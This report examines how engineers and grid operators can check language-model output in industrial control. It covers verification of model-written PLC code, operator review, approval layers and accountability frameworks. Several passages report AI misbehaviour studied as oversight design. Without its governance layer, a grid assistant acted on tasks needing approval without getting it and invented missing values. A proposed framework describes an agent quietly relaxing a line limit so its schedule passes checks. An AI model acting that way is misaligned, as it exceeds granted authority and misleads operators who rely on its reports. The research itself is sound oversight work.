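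Engineers must also make sure that the proof covers the final code. In the version of a method called LLM4PLC that Kim and colleagues tested, the formal check covered only a plan that the model had written. The plan could therefore pass while the code did something else.

A model can still translate an engineer's sentence into the tool's notation, or suggest properties that the engineer forgot, as long as the engineer reads and approves each one. Breaking the program on purpose also helps to test the properties. If someone removes the valve condition from the pump program and the checker still reports no violation, the property is wrong.

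### SemaPLC's checks and results

SemaPLC combines several of these checks in one agent. Researchers at the manufacturer Midea and the robot maker KUKA developed it, and it works as follows:

1. The agent reads the existing project to find the variables and program blocks it must use, then writes the code.
2. It goes through a checklist that the developers wrote. The items include whether something sets every output and whether equipment goes to a safe state during an alarm.
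3. A compiler checks the code as part of the whole project.
4. The agent loads a test copy, forces its inputs to chosen values and compares the outputs with what the requirement calls for.
5. The software around the agent accepts the program only if the logs show that the current version has passed every required check. Any edit cancels all earlier passes. After two failed repairs of the same check, the software reports the task as incomplete.

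People wrote the questions used in the second step, but the agent interprets them and decides whether the code passes, so a plant's records should not describe this step as a human review. The agent also chooses the test scenarios and expected outputs in the fourth step, so a misread requirement could affect those too.

Running the code caught errors that compiling it missed. One task, based on a refinery, required a setpoint of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when a transmitter failed. A draft compiled but used 2,500 in both cases. The agent detected the error when it forced the low-flow signal, and corrected the code.

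Across seven language models, SemaPLC passed 72.6% of the 117 audited tasks on average, compared with 63.9% for the best earlier method. However, a program needed to satisfy only 80% of a task's properties to pass, so it could violate one property out of five and still pass. On 65 tasks adapted from industrial plants, SemaPLC scored 52.2 out of 100 for matching the outputs of a reference program, and the best earlier method scored 31.4. The formal checker that Tu and colleagues used for scoring was especially weak on timers. In a separate analysis, it reached no verdict on any of the 174 properties for programs with a common type of timer.

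The researchers also added the checks one at a time, using a single language model. The score for matching outputs was 23.1 with no checks, 30.3 with the checklist, 43.7 with compilation as well, and 54.1 once the agent could also run the code. Adding the checks in a different order might have divided the gains differently.

Two outside tests measured how reliable SemaPLC's approval is. In PLCWorld, SemaPLC's programs passed its own checks on 89 of the 100 tasks. Those programs then succeeded in 242 of 414 simulated cases and broke a safety rule in 81. Chen and colleagues got a better result with a reconstructed version that used GPT-4o. Of the 75 programs it accepted, 69 were correct, though it also rejected 42 correct ones. The difference may be due to the tasks, since Chen and colleagues compared the outputs of mostly small program blocks, while PLCWorld also simulates what the equipment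 does. Neither test covered the version built into KUKA's own software. Tu and colleagues themselves leave final acceptance to plant-specific tests and commissioning led by engineers.

### Checks for a controller gain

For the heater's proposed gain, the first check is the phase margin over the whole range of flows. The range should include the process gain as well as the dead time. When less water flows past the heater, the same power heats it more, so the process gain may rise at night too. With a process gain of K, the earlier formula becomes:

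phase margin = 90° − (K · Kc / 60) · dead time · (180° / π)

If K rises from 2 to 3 and the dead time is 20 seconds, the margin for Kc = 2.4 falls to −48 degrees. The more cautious Kc = 1.5 has a margin of only 4 degrees, down from 33 when only the dead time changed. In a real heater, the time constant might also rise and offset part of this loss, and the simple formula would no longer apply. The engineer should therefore simulate combinations of K, dead time and time constant. Five values of each make 125 runs, which a computer can finish quickly.

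The engineer should also test three situations that the margin doesn't cover:

- **The heater reaches its limit.** If the target is 50 degrees above the current temperature, Kc = 2.4 immediately asks for 120% power. During the 10 seconds of dead time, the integral term adds another 20 percentage points that the heater can't deliver. Unless the controller stops adding up the error at the limit, the temperature will overshoot while the excess drains away.
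- **The sensor fails.** A broken wire may read as 0 °C, which would make the controller apply full power to hot water. The test should confirm that the program detects an impossible reading and switches to a safe output.
- **An operator switches to manual and back.** Suppose the operator holds the heater at 40% while the controller's stored output is 70%. When the operator returns to automatic, the power should not jump.

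### From the simulator to the plant

Simulations leave out things that matter on site. For instance, PLCWorld doesn't model contact forces, and Chen and colleagues' tests run on simulated time, so they can't show whether a real PLC finishes each scan quickly enough. For a hardware test, engineers load the program onto the same type of PLC the plant uses and connect it to a simulator. They can then measure the scan time, cut the power, unplug a network cable and see how the program restarts.

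During commissioning, engineers run the equipment in manual before allowing automatic control. Where possible, they can run the new program alongside the old one, so that it calculates its outputs but doesn't control anything. For the heater, somebody should be present on the first night of low flow. Testing the new gain only on a busy afternoon would repeat the 10-second test it already passed.

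The team also needs a tested way back to the old version. For the heater, the operator only has to restore Kc = 1.5, but should know in advance how large a swing justifies doing so. Going back to an old program is harder, because reloading it may stop a running pump, and the old program may misread values that the new version stored in a different format. Engineers should therefore practise the switch on the test hardware and time it. If the switch takes 20 minutes and a tank can overflow in five, the operator also needs a way to run the tank by hand.

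### Why a valid power flow does not prove stability

Errors in grid planning can come from using a correct calculation to answer a question it isn't suited to. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem in a review of how language models could help with grid research. For example, a power-flow calculation assumes steady generation and demand, so it can't establish whether the grid will settle again after a disturbance, which depends on how the generators move in the meantime.

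An invented example with a standard textbook model shows the difference. A generator delivers power P through two lines:

P = Pmax · sin δ

Here δ is the angle by which the generator's rotor leads the rest of the grid. The generator delivers 1 unit, and Pmax is 2, so δ is 30 degrees. A short circuit then hits one of the lines, and breakers disconnect that line. Pmax falls to 1.2, and the generator can still deliver 1 unit at an angle of 56 degrees. Power-flow calculations for before and after the fault would both give valid results.

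During the short circuit, however, the generator can't deliver any power while its turbine keeps driving it, so the rotor speeds up and the angle grows. With typical inertia (a constant of 4 seconds on a 60 Hz grid), the breakers have about 67 milliseconds to disconnect the line. The rotor swings and returns if they take 50 milliseconds, but loses step with the grid if they take 100. Neither power-flow calculation includes the breaker time.

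An agent that prepares an interconnection study could therefore run the solver correctly and still report a dangerous plan as stable. The planning engineer has to decide which disturbances to study and confirm that the agent ran a dynamic simulation for them. Meng and colleagues also recommend checking units, network connections and data sources before a run, and constraints and solver warnings afterwards. Engineers also need to investigate when a solver fails to find an answer, because the failure doesn't prove the plan is physically impossible.

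### A record that an investigator can use

If the heater's temperature starts to swing two winters later, investigators will need more than a signed form. Meng and colleagues recommend keeping the sources, assumptions, actual runs and approvals behind each result, including the runs that failed. For the heater, the record could look like this:

| Item | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Model | Name, exact version, settings and date |
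| Prompt | The full text, including the dead time of 10 seconds and the request for a fast response |
| Data | The response curve, with the time and water flow at which someone recorded it |
| Answer | The model's complete reply |
| Tests | Every run and its result, with the conditions and software versions |
| Changes by people | What each person changed or rejected, and why |
| Approval | The approver's name, what they reviewed and which version they approved |

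The plant has to save the answer itself, because the same prompt may produce a different one later, and the developer may have withdrawn the model by then. For code, the record should include a digital fingerprint, a short value calculated from the file, which changes if anyone edits the file. SemaPLC uses one to confirm that the program it delivers is the one that compiled. Investigators could use the fingerprint to check whether the PLC ran the version that the team tested. The plant should limit access to the record, since prompts can contain sensitive details about the plant, and keep it as long as the code or setting is in use.

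### Does checking use up the time saved?

The best available figure for time saved comes from a company that uses its own tool. Tu and colleagues cite internal project reports of an average 45% reduction in PLC development time. A typical custom project takes one person about a month, so this would save roughly nine working days. They don't explain how the projects measured the saving or whether it includes time for independent review and commissioning. If those took four extra days because a model wrote the code, the plant would still save five. The extra time would be shorter if the plant already tests handwritten code just as thoroughly.

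On 18 PLCWorld tasks, SemaPLC typically used about 524,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process) and took just under four minutes per task, compared with 11,500 tokens and under two minutes for GPT-5.5 alone. A few minutes is small compared with an engineer's working day, but more computing doesn't always help. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of candidate programs from five to eight, they used 39% more tokens but got no more correct programs.

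The main burden is the time people spend writing properties, reading counterexamples and witnessing tests, and none of these studies measured that time. Meng and colleagues suggest comparing the same tasks with and without a language model, recording how long people spend on verification, and planting errors such as outdated rules or wrong units.

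## How should control-room operators check a model's advice while the plant runs?

The plant keeps changing while operators check a model's advice, so how carefully they can check it depends on how soon they have to act.

### How much time there is for a review

The times below are typical for an electricity grid.

| Decision | Time available | Who or what can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Protection: disconnect a short-circuited line | About a tenth of a second | A relay, with settings that engineers chose in advance |
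| Regulation: keep generation and demand in balance | A few seconds | Automatic control, within limits set in advance |
| Dispatch: set the output of power stations | About five minutes in US markets | Software, with an operator who can step in |
| Correcting a dangerous overload | At most 30 minutes for the most serious cases in North America | An operator, who can review a few recommendations |
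| Maintenance: approve an outage | Usually days | A reviewer, who can examine each request |

Operators can't spend all of the available time judging a recommendation, because the model takes time to answer and the action takes time to work. Suppose a line can carry an overload for 15 minutes, the model answers in 10 seconds, and a power station takes 8 minutes to reduce its output. The operator then has just under 7 minutes to judge the recommendation, or a little over 2 minutes for each if three arrive together. By comparison, CAISO's analysts used to spend about three and a half minutes on an average outage request, which was routine work.

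Engineers usually have more time to check grid studies. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes agents that run simulation tools for a transmission operator and lists traceability and human oversight among the requirements. An engineer can read through the steps of such a study before anyone relies on it.

Operators can't approve each command when a model regulates equipment, because a model that sent a command every four seconds would need 900 approvals an hour. Engineers have to decide in advance what the model may do, and ordinary software has to enforce those limits. A waterworks might let a model set a pump's speed between 60% and 80% and change it by at most 5 percentage points in ten minutes. The software would end the model's control of the pump if the tank level left a set range. Engineers can review these limits as carefully as relay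 settings because the review takes place before the model runs anything.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how quickly operators can run out of time for a review. It cut power to more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The investigators' explanation does not involve AI. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of Europe's transmission operators, gives the timeline. Voltage began to vary significantly at 10:30. At 12:32:57, 355 MW of generation in Granada disconnected, and another 1,655 MW followed about 20 seconds later. By 12:33:21, all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

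The problem was high voltage. Grid operators can lower voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power (the part of the electricity flow that affects voltage but does no useful work). At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Staff switched the reactors manually and couldn't connect the rest in time. Advice from a language model would have been useless at 12:33, but it might have helped between 10:30 and 12:30 if the model had diagnosed the problem correctly and somebody had checked its answer.

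Both countries' systems automatically began cutting off customers to rescue the grid, but this couldn't stop the blackout either, because high voltage was causing the collapse. Limits and automatic responses work only for the kinds of event their designers planned for. According to Enlit, an energy industry outlet, the investigators want grid operators to plan for rapid voltage changes by keeping enough fast-acting voltage support in reserve and setting suitable alarms.

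### An approval step on a model of the Greek grid

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested a control-room assistant on a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid, which uses measurements from the real one. The operator types a question, and the assistant handles it as follows:

1. The language model chooses one of nine approved tools and fills in the inputs, such as a date.
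2. A separate program, which the researchers call the governance layer, checks that the tool is on the list and the inputs are valid. It also stops the model after five steps.
3. If the tool has side effects, the layer waits for the operator's approval. An approval covers only that tool with those inputs, works once, and by default expires after five minutes.
4. Conventional software retrieves the data or calculates the power flows.
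5. The model writes an answer with placeholders for the numbers, and the layer fills in the values with their units, times and sources.

None of the nine tools can switch equipment. The three that need approval simulate the loss of a line or start a forecast, so a wrong approval would do little direct harm.

The researchers wrote 118 tasks. Most were ordinary questions and simulations, and others involved missing data, failed services or attempts to make the model break the rules. They ran each task five times with Mistral-Nemo, a small model, which completed the task in 93.7% of the 590 runs. It chose the right tool and inputs in 96.5% of the 310 runs on ordinary questions and simulations.

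They then ran the tasks three times with each of four models, for a total of 1,416 runs.

| Model | Right tool and inputs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 96.8% | 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.7% | 92.4% |
| Command-R 35B | 94.6% | 91.0% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 93.5% | 89.8% |

The researchers had developed the assistant with Mistral-Nemo, which probably gave that model an advantage. In all 1,416 runs, the layer blocked every unapproved tool and action, enforced the step limit, and let through only numbers that came from the data or the request. All four models ran on a single graphics card, so a utility could use such an assistant without sending its data to a cloud provider.

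Mylonas and colleagues removed the layer and ran the tasks three more times with Mistral-Nemo to find out how much it contributed. All 45 runs that required approval went ahead without getting it. Only 39.2% of the answers contained numbers that the data supported, and the model invented values in all 30 runs with missing data.

Without the layer, the share of completed tasks fell from 94.1% to 29.1%. This exaggerates the difference, because some tasks counted as complete only if the layer's own error message or approval request appeared. On ordinary questions and simulations, the share fell from 92.5% to 47.3%. The model still chose the right tool almost as often, so the layer helped mainly by keeping unsupported numbers off the screen.

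The researchers also removed the approval step alone. All 45 actions again went ahead, while the other rules still held. It is nearly true by definition that the actions would go ahead, since nothing was left to make the software wait for an operator.

### A recorded approval can still be a bad one

In the Greek tests, the test program gave the approvals automatically, and no working operators took part. The results show that the software can prevent unapproved actions, but not whether people would approve the right ones.

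In three runs, the request was to simulate the loss of two lines, but the model proposed simulating the loss of only one. These runs still passed the approval test, which checks whether the action matches what the operator approved. If an operator approved such a proposal, the record would show no error, but the simulation would not answer the original question, because a grid may survive the loss of either line alone and fail if it loses both.

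Approval rates can hide an operator's failure to catch errors. Suppose a model makes 200 recommendations and 10 are wrong. One operator approves all 200, so 95% of the approvals are correct, but the operator has caught none of the errors. Another approves 185, refusing 8 of the wrong recommendations and 7 good ones. The second operator is a much more useful check, despite agreeing with the model less often.

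*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) proposes a way to collect better evidence about an AI assistant's advice at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Control-room staff would rate each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and the software would compare the staff's commands with its recommendations. The designers have not yet tested this. Operators who miss an error will rate the suggestion as correct, so someone else should compare a sample of the recommendations with what happened afterwards.

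Mylonas and colleagues next plan to have the same operators work with and without the assistant in a simulated control room. They will measure the operators' speed, their errors and whether they notice when the assistant has used the wrong data.

### What the operator needs on the screen

A model can use the wrong data to answer a question. In 11 of the 310 runs on ordinary questions and simulations, Mistral-Nemo chose the wrong tool or input. For example, it read the generation forecast when the question was about demand, read solar power when the question was about wind, or picked the neighbouring hour. The governance layer didn't block these answers because the numbers were all genuine. Each answer shows where its numbers came from and which time they refer to, so an attentive operator can spot the mistake.

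Source and time are only part of what an operator needs. In this invented example, a water tank with a surface of 1,000 square metres overflows at a level of 4.0 metres. Two equal pumps together deliver 300 cubic metres an hour, and customers use about 200. At 22:00 a model recommends stopping one pump. The screen could show the following:

| Information | Entry for the water tank |
|---|---|
| Source and time of each number | Level 3.4 m (tank sensor, 21:59); inflow 300 m³/h (inlet meter, 21:59); demand 200 m³/h (forecast from 18:00) |
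| Assumptions | No burst pipe or large fire tonight |
| Effect of the recommendation | Level falls to about 3.0 m by 06:00 |
| Effect of doing nothing | Tank overflows at about 04:00 |
| Uncertainty | Demand may be 150 to 250 m³/h, so the overflow could come between 02:00 and 10:00 |
| Alternative | Keep both pumps on until midnight, when the level should be about 3.6 m, then decide |

Conventional software can calculate the last four rows. With both pumps on, the tank gains 100 cubic metres an hour, so the level rises by 10 centimetres an hour and takes six hours to rise the remaining 60 centimetres. The operator can see that an overflow is at least four hours away, which is enough time to call a colleague. A bare instruction to stop the pump could make the decision seem urgent.

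The uncertainty estimate should come from calculations such as these or from the record of past forecasts. A statement of 90% confidence in a language model's output means little unless somebody has checked how often such statements turn out to be right.

An assistant should also name the measurements it doesn't have. According to pv magazine, operators in the Iberian blackout had no live view of the gap between the reactive power the grid required and what generators were supplying. A language model with the same data would have lacked this information too, and a fluent summary might have made the omission harder to notice.

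### Checking against other sensors and simulations

If the operator keeps both pumps on and the tank sensor still shows 3.4 metres at midnight, either customers have used 300 cubic metres an hour or the sensor is stuck. A flow meter on the tank's outlet can show which. If it has shown 200 cubic metres an hour all evening, the tank has gained 200 cubic metres and its level should be 3.6 metres. The operator should then plan for the higher level and send somebody to look at the tank.

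Asking the model again wouldn't have helped, because it would have used the same stuck sensor. A simulation starting from 3.4 metres would have repeated the error.

Operators also need to know how a simulation simplifies the real system. The Greek digital twin divides the measured total demand equally among 20 points on the grid, but Athens uses far more electricity than a rural area. The calculation is repeatable and its numbers are traceable, but it may still show the wrong line as overloaded. Before anyone switches equipment based on such a result, they should repeat the calculation with the control room's own estimate of the current flows.

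A language model's general knowledge of the grid is not a good substitute for these checks. *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (Behr, 2025) reports that language models did poorly when EPRI tested them on what grid engineers should know, though OpenAI's GPT-5 did best. Newer models may do better, but they still can't detect a stuck sensor unless another measurement shows the fault.

### Refusing advice and running without it

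An operator should be able to refuse a recommendation as easily as accept it. The operator could pick a reason from a short list on the screen, such as old data, conflicting readings or too little time to check, instead of having to write an explanation. "Too little time" should count as an acceptable reason, because it shows managers that the procedure needs changing.

Managers shouldn't reward operators for agreeing with the model or discipline them just because a refusal later turns out to be wrong. Operators still have to answer for careless decisions, but reviewers should judge both approvals and refusals by what the operator knew at the time.

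When an approval request expires, the software should treat it as a refusal, because conditions may have changed since the model gave its advice. The Greek assistant's five-minute limit is sensible for a simulation. For a real switching action, engineers would have to base the limit on how fast the grid can change. They also have to check what happens if nobody acts, since doing nothing can be the most dangerous option.

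Operators also need a way to work without the assistant. It may be least available during an emergency, when several people use it at once. The Greek assistant typically answered in 1.9 seconds with one user and 6.9 seconds with eight simultaneous users. With four or eight users, 3 of 180 requests failed because the language model took too long to respond.

When an assistant only advises, operators can fall back on the ordinary control-room display. On the Greek display, they need five to eight steps to get the same information instead of one question, which is slower but manageable for someone who knows the display. Mylonas and colleagues also tested a version that replaced the language model with fixed rules. It completed 77.4% of the ordinary questions and simulations, compared with 92.5% for the full assistant, and broke none of the layer's rules. A utility could keep such a version for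 simple requests, though it couldn't handle any task with several steps.

If a model sends commands itself, the plant should have set rules for when a conventional controller takes over, for instance when data are more than a minute old, two sensors disagree, or the model stops responding. Any operator on shift should also be able to switch to that controller without asking a manager. After the switch, the software must cancel the model's outstanding commands and approval requests so that none takes effect later.

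The water tank could have a separate level switch that stops both pumps at 3.8 metres, even if the model has failed and the only operator on duty is dealing with a burst pipe. Staff should test this switch regularly and, as Bainbridge advised, practise running the process by hand.

### When too many players can make large moves

Even if every operator judges advice well, their decisions can combine badly. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a RAND working paper, explored such effects with a game-theory model of a grid. The paper calls its players operators, but they are not control rooms. Some are generators that decide how much power to produce, and others are load aggregators, which decide how much electricity their customers take. In simplified form, the score for the whole grid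 is:

score = benefit of consumption − cost of generation − λ · |supply − demand|

The vertical bars mean the size of the gap between supply and demand, and λ is large enough that this gap lowers the score substantially. Scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better.

In each of 1,000 rounds, the simulation picks one player at random. That player can change its output or load unless a communication failure has cut it off. Players usually choose good options but occasionally choose bad ones. Players with AI can choose any possible action, while those without it can choose only actions close to their current one. The researchers tried 1, 3, 6, 10 and 12 AI-equipped players of each type, and ran 50 simulations for each case.

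With only a few AI-equipped players, the score rose and stayed high, ending at around −15,000 on average. With more of them, the score rose faster, but more simulations then fell towards a much lower score, about −4.5 million in the researchers' baseline runs. No baseline run that reached that lower score recovered.

Tapia and colleagues attribute the fall to the size of the mistakes. A player with every option available can occasionally make a large, bad move. The next player may be unable to correct it, because a generator can only partly offset an aggregator's mistake, each player can change only a limited amount, and the next player may also choose badly. A player limited to small moves makes small mistakes, which others can easily correct.

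When the researchers restricted the AI-equipped players to small moves as well, the simulations settled at about −970,000, which was worse than the best results but much better than the low score. The researchers suggest that a wider but still limited range of moves might do better.

The AI in these simulations was a rule that gave some players a longer list of options, not a language model. The players with AI behaved like those in the original model by Wang and colleagues, and the RAND researchers added the restriction on players without AI. The result can therefore also be read as evidence that a simulated grid is more stable when most players make small moves, whether or not they use AI.

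The simulated players don't interpret anything, so the size of the moves explains the fall better than a popular account from RAND, which says that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves. The researchers also tested AI that let players act more often, lose their connection less often or choose the best option more often, and none of these changes caused a similar fall.

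The working paper has not been formally peer reviewed and could not fully reproduce the original model's results. It also didn't simulate overloaded lines or cascading failures. Its numbers therefore can't show how many utilities could safely use language models. The paper does support limiting how far any automated decision can move the grid at once.

### Who can see the combined effect?

Suppose ten companies use assistants built on the same language model. Each assistant recommends moving 100 MW of flexible demand, such as car charging, to 02:00 because electricity will be cheap then. Each operator confirms that the local network can carry 100 MW and approves the move. Together they add 1,000 MW of demand at 02:00, but no operator's screen shows the total.

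Some organisations do have a wider view. In North America, reliability coordinators such as CAISO monitor areas that cover many utilities, and Europe has regional coordination centres. According to TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout*, EU rules led these centres to set up an investigation group after the Iberian blackout. An investigation can explain a bad combination of decisions only after it has happened.

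Wider monitoring also depends on good local data. In its statement on the blackout, ENTSO-E (2026) says that local developments can affect the whole system and recommends better monitoring and closer data exchange. During the blackout, many generators of less than 1 MW disconnected, including solar panels on houses. The investigators had to estimate how much power these generators supplied, and a single inverter company reported the disconnections they cite.

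A coordinator would currently be unlikely to recognise that ten similar decisions came from the same model. RAND recommends that regulators require power companies to report any use of AI in the electricity system and provide test environments for it. An earlier RAND study, *The use of AI for improving energy security* (van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, 2024), also advises companies to tell the regulator about AI they intend to use, and advises regulators of different sectors to exchange knowledge regularly.

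The coordinator would also need the companies' planned changes in demand before they took effect, because a list of AI tools wouldn't reveal the extra 1,000 MW. The coordinator could then add up the changes without knowing which ones a model had recommended. Testing ten copies of the assistant on one simulated grid might reveal the problem earlier. North American reliability coordinators already have the authority to order utilities to change their plans, but they have to find out about the extra demand before 02:00.

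## How do proposed frameworks divide responsibility between people and models?

Government agencies and researchers have proposed several schemes for dividing work and duties between people and models. All hold people or organisations accountable, but most don't specify who is accountable for which decision. None of the proposals reports a trial of the scheme itself in a working plant.

### What the agencies ask of owners and vendors

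On 3 December 2025, CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and agencies from five other countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology. One of its four principles begins, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." The agencies reason that people build the tools that keep a plant safe and that AI is another such tool, but they don't specify which people are responsible.

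The guidance also warns that language models can produce plausible but false information, and concludes that they "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. It doesn't define a safety decision. Closing a fuel valve because the pressure is too high surely counts. Choosing the heater's gain is harder to classify, because the PI loop is ordinary control but a bad gain can make the separate temperature switch act more often. An engineer who asks a model for a gain and then calculates the loop's phase margin seems to comply either way, because the engineer makes the decision.

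CISA and its partner agencies give the asset owner most of the work. The owner should first ask whether established technology would meet the need. If not, the owner should agree on roles with the AI manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any integrator, partly so that responsibility is clear after an incident. If a model only advises, its recommendations can go through the plant's existing management-of-change process. The agencies urge more caution where AI acts directly, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, but they don't rule it out.

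The owner should also keep an inventory of AI components, log their inputs and outputs, and record the AI under an identity separate from those of users and ordinary machines. These measures would help investigators if an agent had changed a setting, but not if an engineer had copied 2.4 from a chat window and entered it under their own login.

Vendors' duties are mostly things that owners should demand from them. Contracts should require vendors to disclose AI features and where the models run. Vendors should also warn customers if they discover that the AI can give improper advice, and operators should be able to switch AI features off. Owners should set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual operation, and add AI failures to their safety and incident procedures.

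The guidance is voluntary, and a small utility may lack the bargaining power to get such terms from a large vendor.

The US Department of Homeland Security had earlier assigned duties to model developers directly, in a voluntary framework for AI in critical infrastructure published in November 2024. The framework was written with an advisory board of technology executives, infrastructure companies and civil society groups, and it also covered cloud providers, infrastructure owners, civil society and government. Developers were to test their models for dangerous capabilities, and owners were to monitor how AI performed in use and share the results with developers.

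In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the advisory board, and the department ended the memberships of its advisory committees. It is unclear whether the department still recommends the framework, so it is best treated as a historical document.

*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announces a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary US technical guidance. The profile is meant to help operators choose risk management practices and tell developers and suppliers what operators need, such as predictable behaviour and safe failure. The note does not assign roles yet. The profile would apply NIST's more general *AI Risk Management Framework*, which is also under revision.

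### How much a model may do by itself

The research proposals mostly start from how much a model may do before a person steps in. In their review of 66 studies on building systems, Neubauer and colleagues define four responsibility boundaries:

1. The model recommends something, and a person decides and acts.
2. The model produces code, a report or a set of parameters, and a person reviews it before anyone uses it.
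3. The model issues commands with immediate effect where little is at stake, such as comfort temperatures in an office.
4. The model issues commands that affect safety, such as an emergency boiler shutdown, without human oversight.

The heater's gain belongs at the second boundary. The reviewers placed four studies at the third and none at the fourth. They want designers to choose a boundary deliberately instead of accepting whatever the software allows.

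The boundaries are not always easy to apply. In one trial, a model set temperatures in a real office for about seven and a half weeks. Neubauer and colleagues say this trial had a human in the loop because occupants gave feedback, and they don't list it among the four studies at the third boundary. But occupants who complain of the cold are reacting to a command that has already taken effect. One person classified all 66 studies, so another reader might have sorted some differently.

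The review found none of the applications it covered ready for routine use in industry. It proposes six minimum safeguards for those closest to being ready. The model should work from trusted documents, and a qualified person should review anything related to safety. The system should have fixed limits outside the model and a fallback controller or manual override that works without it. The building's staff should also log prompts, outputs and overrides, and test the model on data from the real building before using it.

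*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) is mainly about robots and other AI with a physical body, but its four modes of oversight cover infrastructure more broadly.

| Mode | What people do | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Nothing in routine operation, which stays within preset limits | Balancing a grid within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Watch, interrupt and take over | Predicting maintenance, steady operation |
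| Human in the loop | Approve each action that could do serious harm | Restoring service after an outage |
| Human in command | Set goals, safety limits and the point at which the AI must escalate | Large failures and other crises |

One plant can use several modes at once. A waterworks might let a model schedule pump inspections while someone watches, but require approval before it reopens a water main.

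The last mode depends on people setting limits in advance. In the final seconds of the Iberian blackout, for example, nobody could have set new goals for an AI system.

### When a model may have more freedom

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes rules for deciding how much autonomy each action should have. His subject is software security, where related models increasingly write a program, defend it and search it for weaknesses. His five levels run from manual work to full autonomy. In between are advice, approval of each action, and bounded autonomy, in which the model acts within limits while a person watches. Five criteria determine the highest permissible level:

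- how much harm a wrong action could do
- whether someone can undo it, and how quickly
- whether a competent person has time to review it
- whether an independent check exists
- whether an attacker could influence the inputs, or the action changes the AI or its checks

For example, a model may rank security alerts by itself, but a person must approve changes to login code. A person must always decide whether to change the requirements, widen the model's limits or replace the model.

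The fourth criterion rules out a second model that shares the first one's blind spots. Ghanem wants organisations to measure this with a ratio, which comes down to:

ρ = miss rate on the model's own faults / miss rate on faults from elsewhere

Suppose a checking model misses 10% of the faults that engineers planted but 30% of those that the code-writing model made. The ratio of the second rate to the first, ρ, is then 3. Out of 100 faults by the code-writing model, the checker misses 30 instead of the 10 expected from the test with planted faults. If ρ is 1, the checker misses both kinds of fault at the same rate. Organisations should repeat the measurement whenever they change either model.

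Ghanem concedes that a good check doesn't have to be human. In an experiment he cites, taking a majority vote among three generated programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Static analysers and proof tools don't share a language model's tendencies. He argues that three functions still need people: deciding what the system should do, answering for it, and stopping it when an attacker may have compromised every automated check. The need for people to answer for the system partly reflects current law, which he accepts could change.

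An agent can also gain autonomy in stages as evidence accumulates. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose this in *A-CPES* for grid agents that take a goal, gather data, run conventional solvers and turn the results into switching orders. Engineers would choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately, as they do the setting of a protective relay, and check it again after any change, including a change to the agent's memory or tools. The scale starts at A0, where the grid doesn't use an agent.

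| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence for promotion |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Read data | Sources are labelled, and staff can replay what the agent did |
| A2 | Advise on permitted kinds of problem | There are clear reasons for accepting or rejecting its advice |
| A3 | Relax permitted constraints when a problem has no solution, without acting on the result | In rare conditions, it relaxes the physically less important ones |
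| A4 | Act within set limits | Every intermediate step stays within limits, and no two promises use the same reserve |
| A5 | Use the full range of permissions under supervision | Staff have taken over successfully in drills under rare conditions |

The evidence must come from rare conditions because a year of quiet operation shows little about how the agent behaves in a storm. At A4 and A5, grid operators must also regularly withdraw the agent and measure whether the staff on duty can take over in time. These tests would detect the loss of skill that Bainbridge worried about.

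The permission at A3 addresses a problem that an ordinary check can miss. Suppose no generation schedule satisfies every constraint, and an agent raises a line's limit from 500 to 525 MW. It then finds a schedule that puts 520 MW on the line, which passes a check against the new limit. Zhang and colleagues argue that the agent has used authority nobody gave it. They propose listing beforehand which constraints an agent may relax, and adding a separate check that can reject the changed problem before anyone solves it.

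They also claim that an agent is of little use unless it takes over the whole sequence, from understanding the goal to remembering the result. This seems too strong, since CAISO's outage tool is in production even though it can't switch equipment. Nobody has yet tested the framework's eight predicted failure modes, including the relaxed constraint, on a working grid.

### Who answers, and what they can trace

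Ghanem separates three human roles. An operator carries out or approves individual actions. A supervisor adjusts the model's limits within policy, watches it work, stops it when necessary and audits a sample afterwards. An accountable owner is responsible for the requirements, decides which actions the model may take by itself, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the outcome.

These terms don't match a plant's job titles. His operator could be an engineer who approves a program. His accountable owner is a named person, whereas an asset owner is usually a company. The accountable owner must also be independent of the team that builds or runs the models, so an engineering manager whose department chose the model and uses it every day might not qualify.

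*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) divides accountability into four layers according to distance from the model. The layers are derived from 122 studies and 12 regulatory and standards documents.

| Layer | What it covers | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model, its version and its training | Model provider, and anyone who trained it further |
| 2 | The software around it, including document search, filters and logs | Application developer and deploying organisation |
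| 3 | Human review and the right to overrule | Deploying organisation and a professional in the field |
| 4 | Roles, audits, incidents and redress | Deploying organisation |

The first three layers can each involve two parties, which brings back the problem of many hands. To address this, the framework requires that investigators be able to trace every approval, override and change of settings to a named individual.

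The deploying organisation can give orders within the upper three layers but has no authority over the model provider. It can instead choose another model, negotiate a contract or rely on regulation. According to Chaturvedi and colleagues, accountability in practice most often breaks down between the organisation and the provider.

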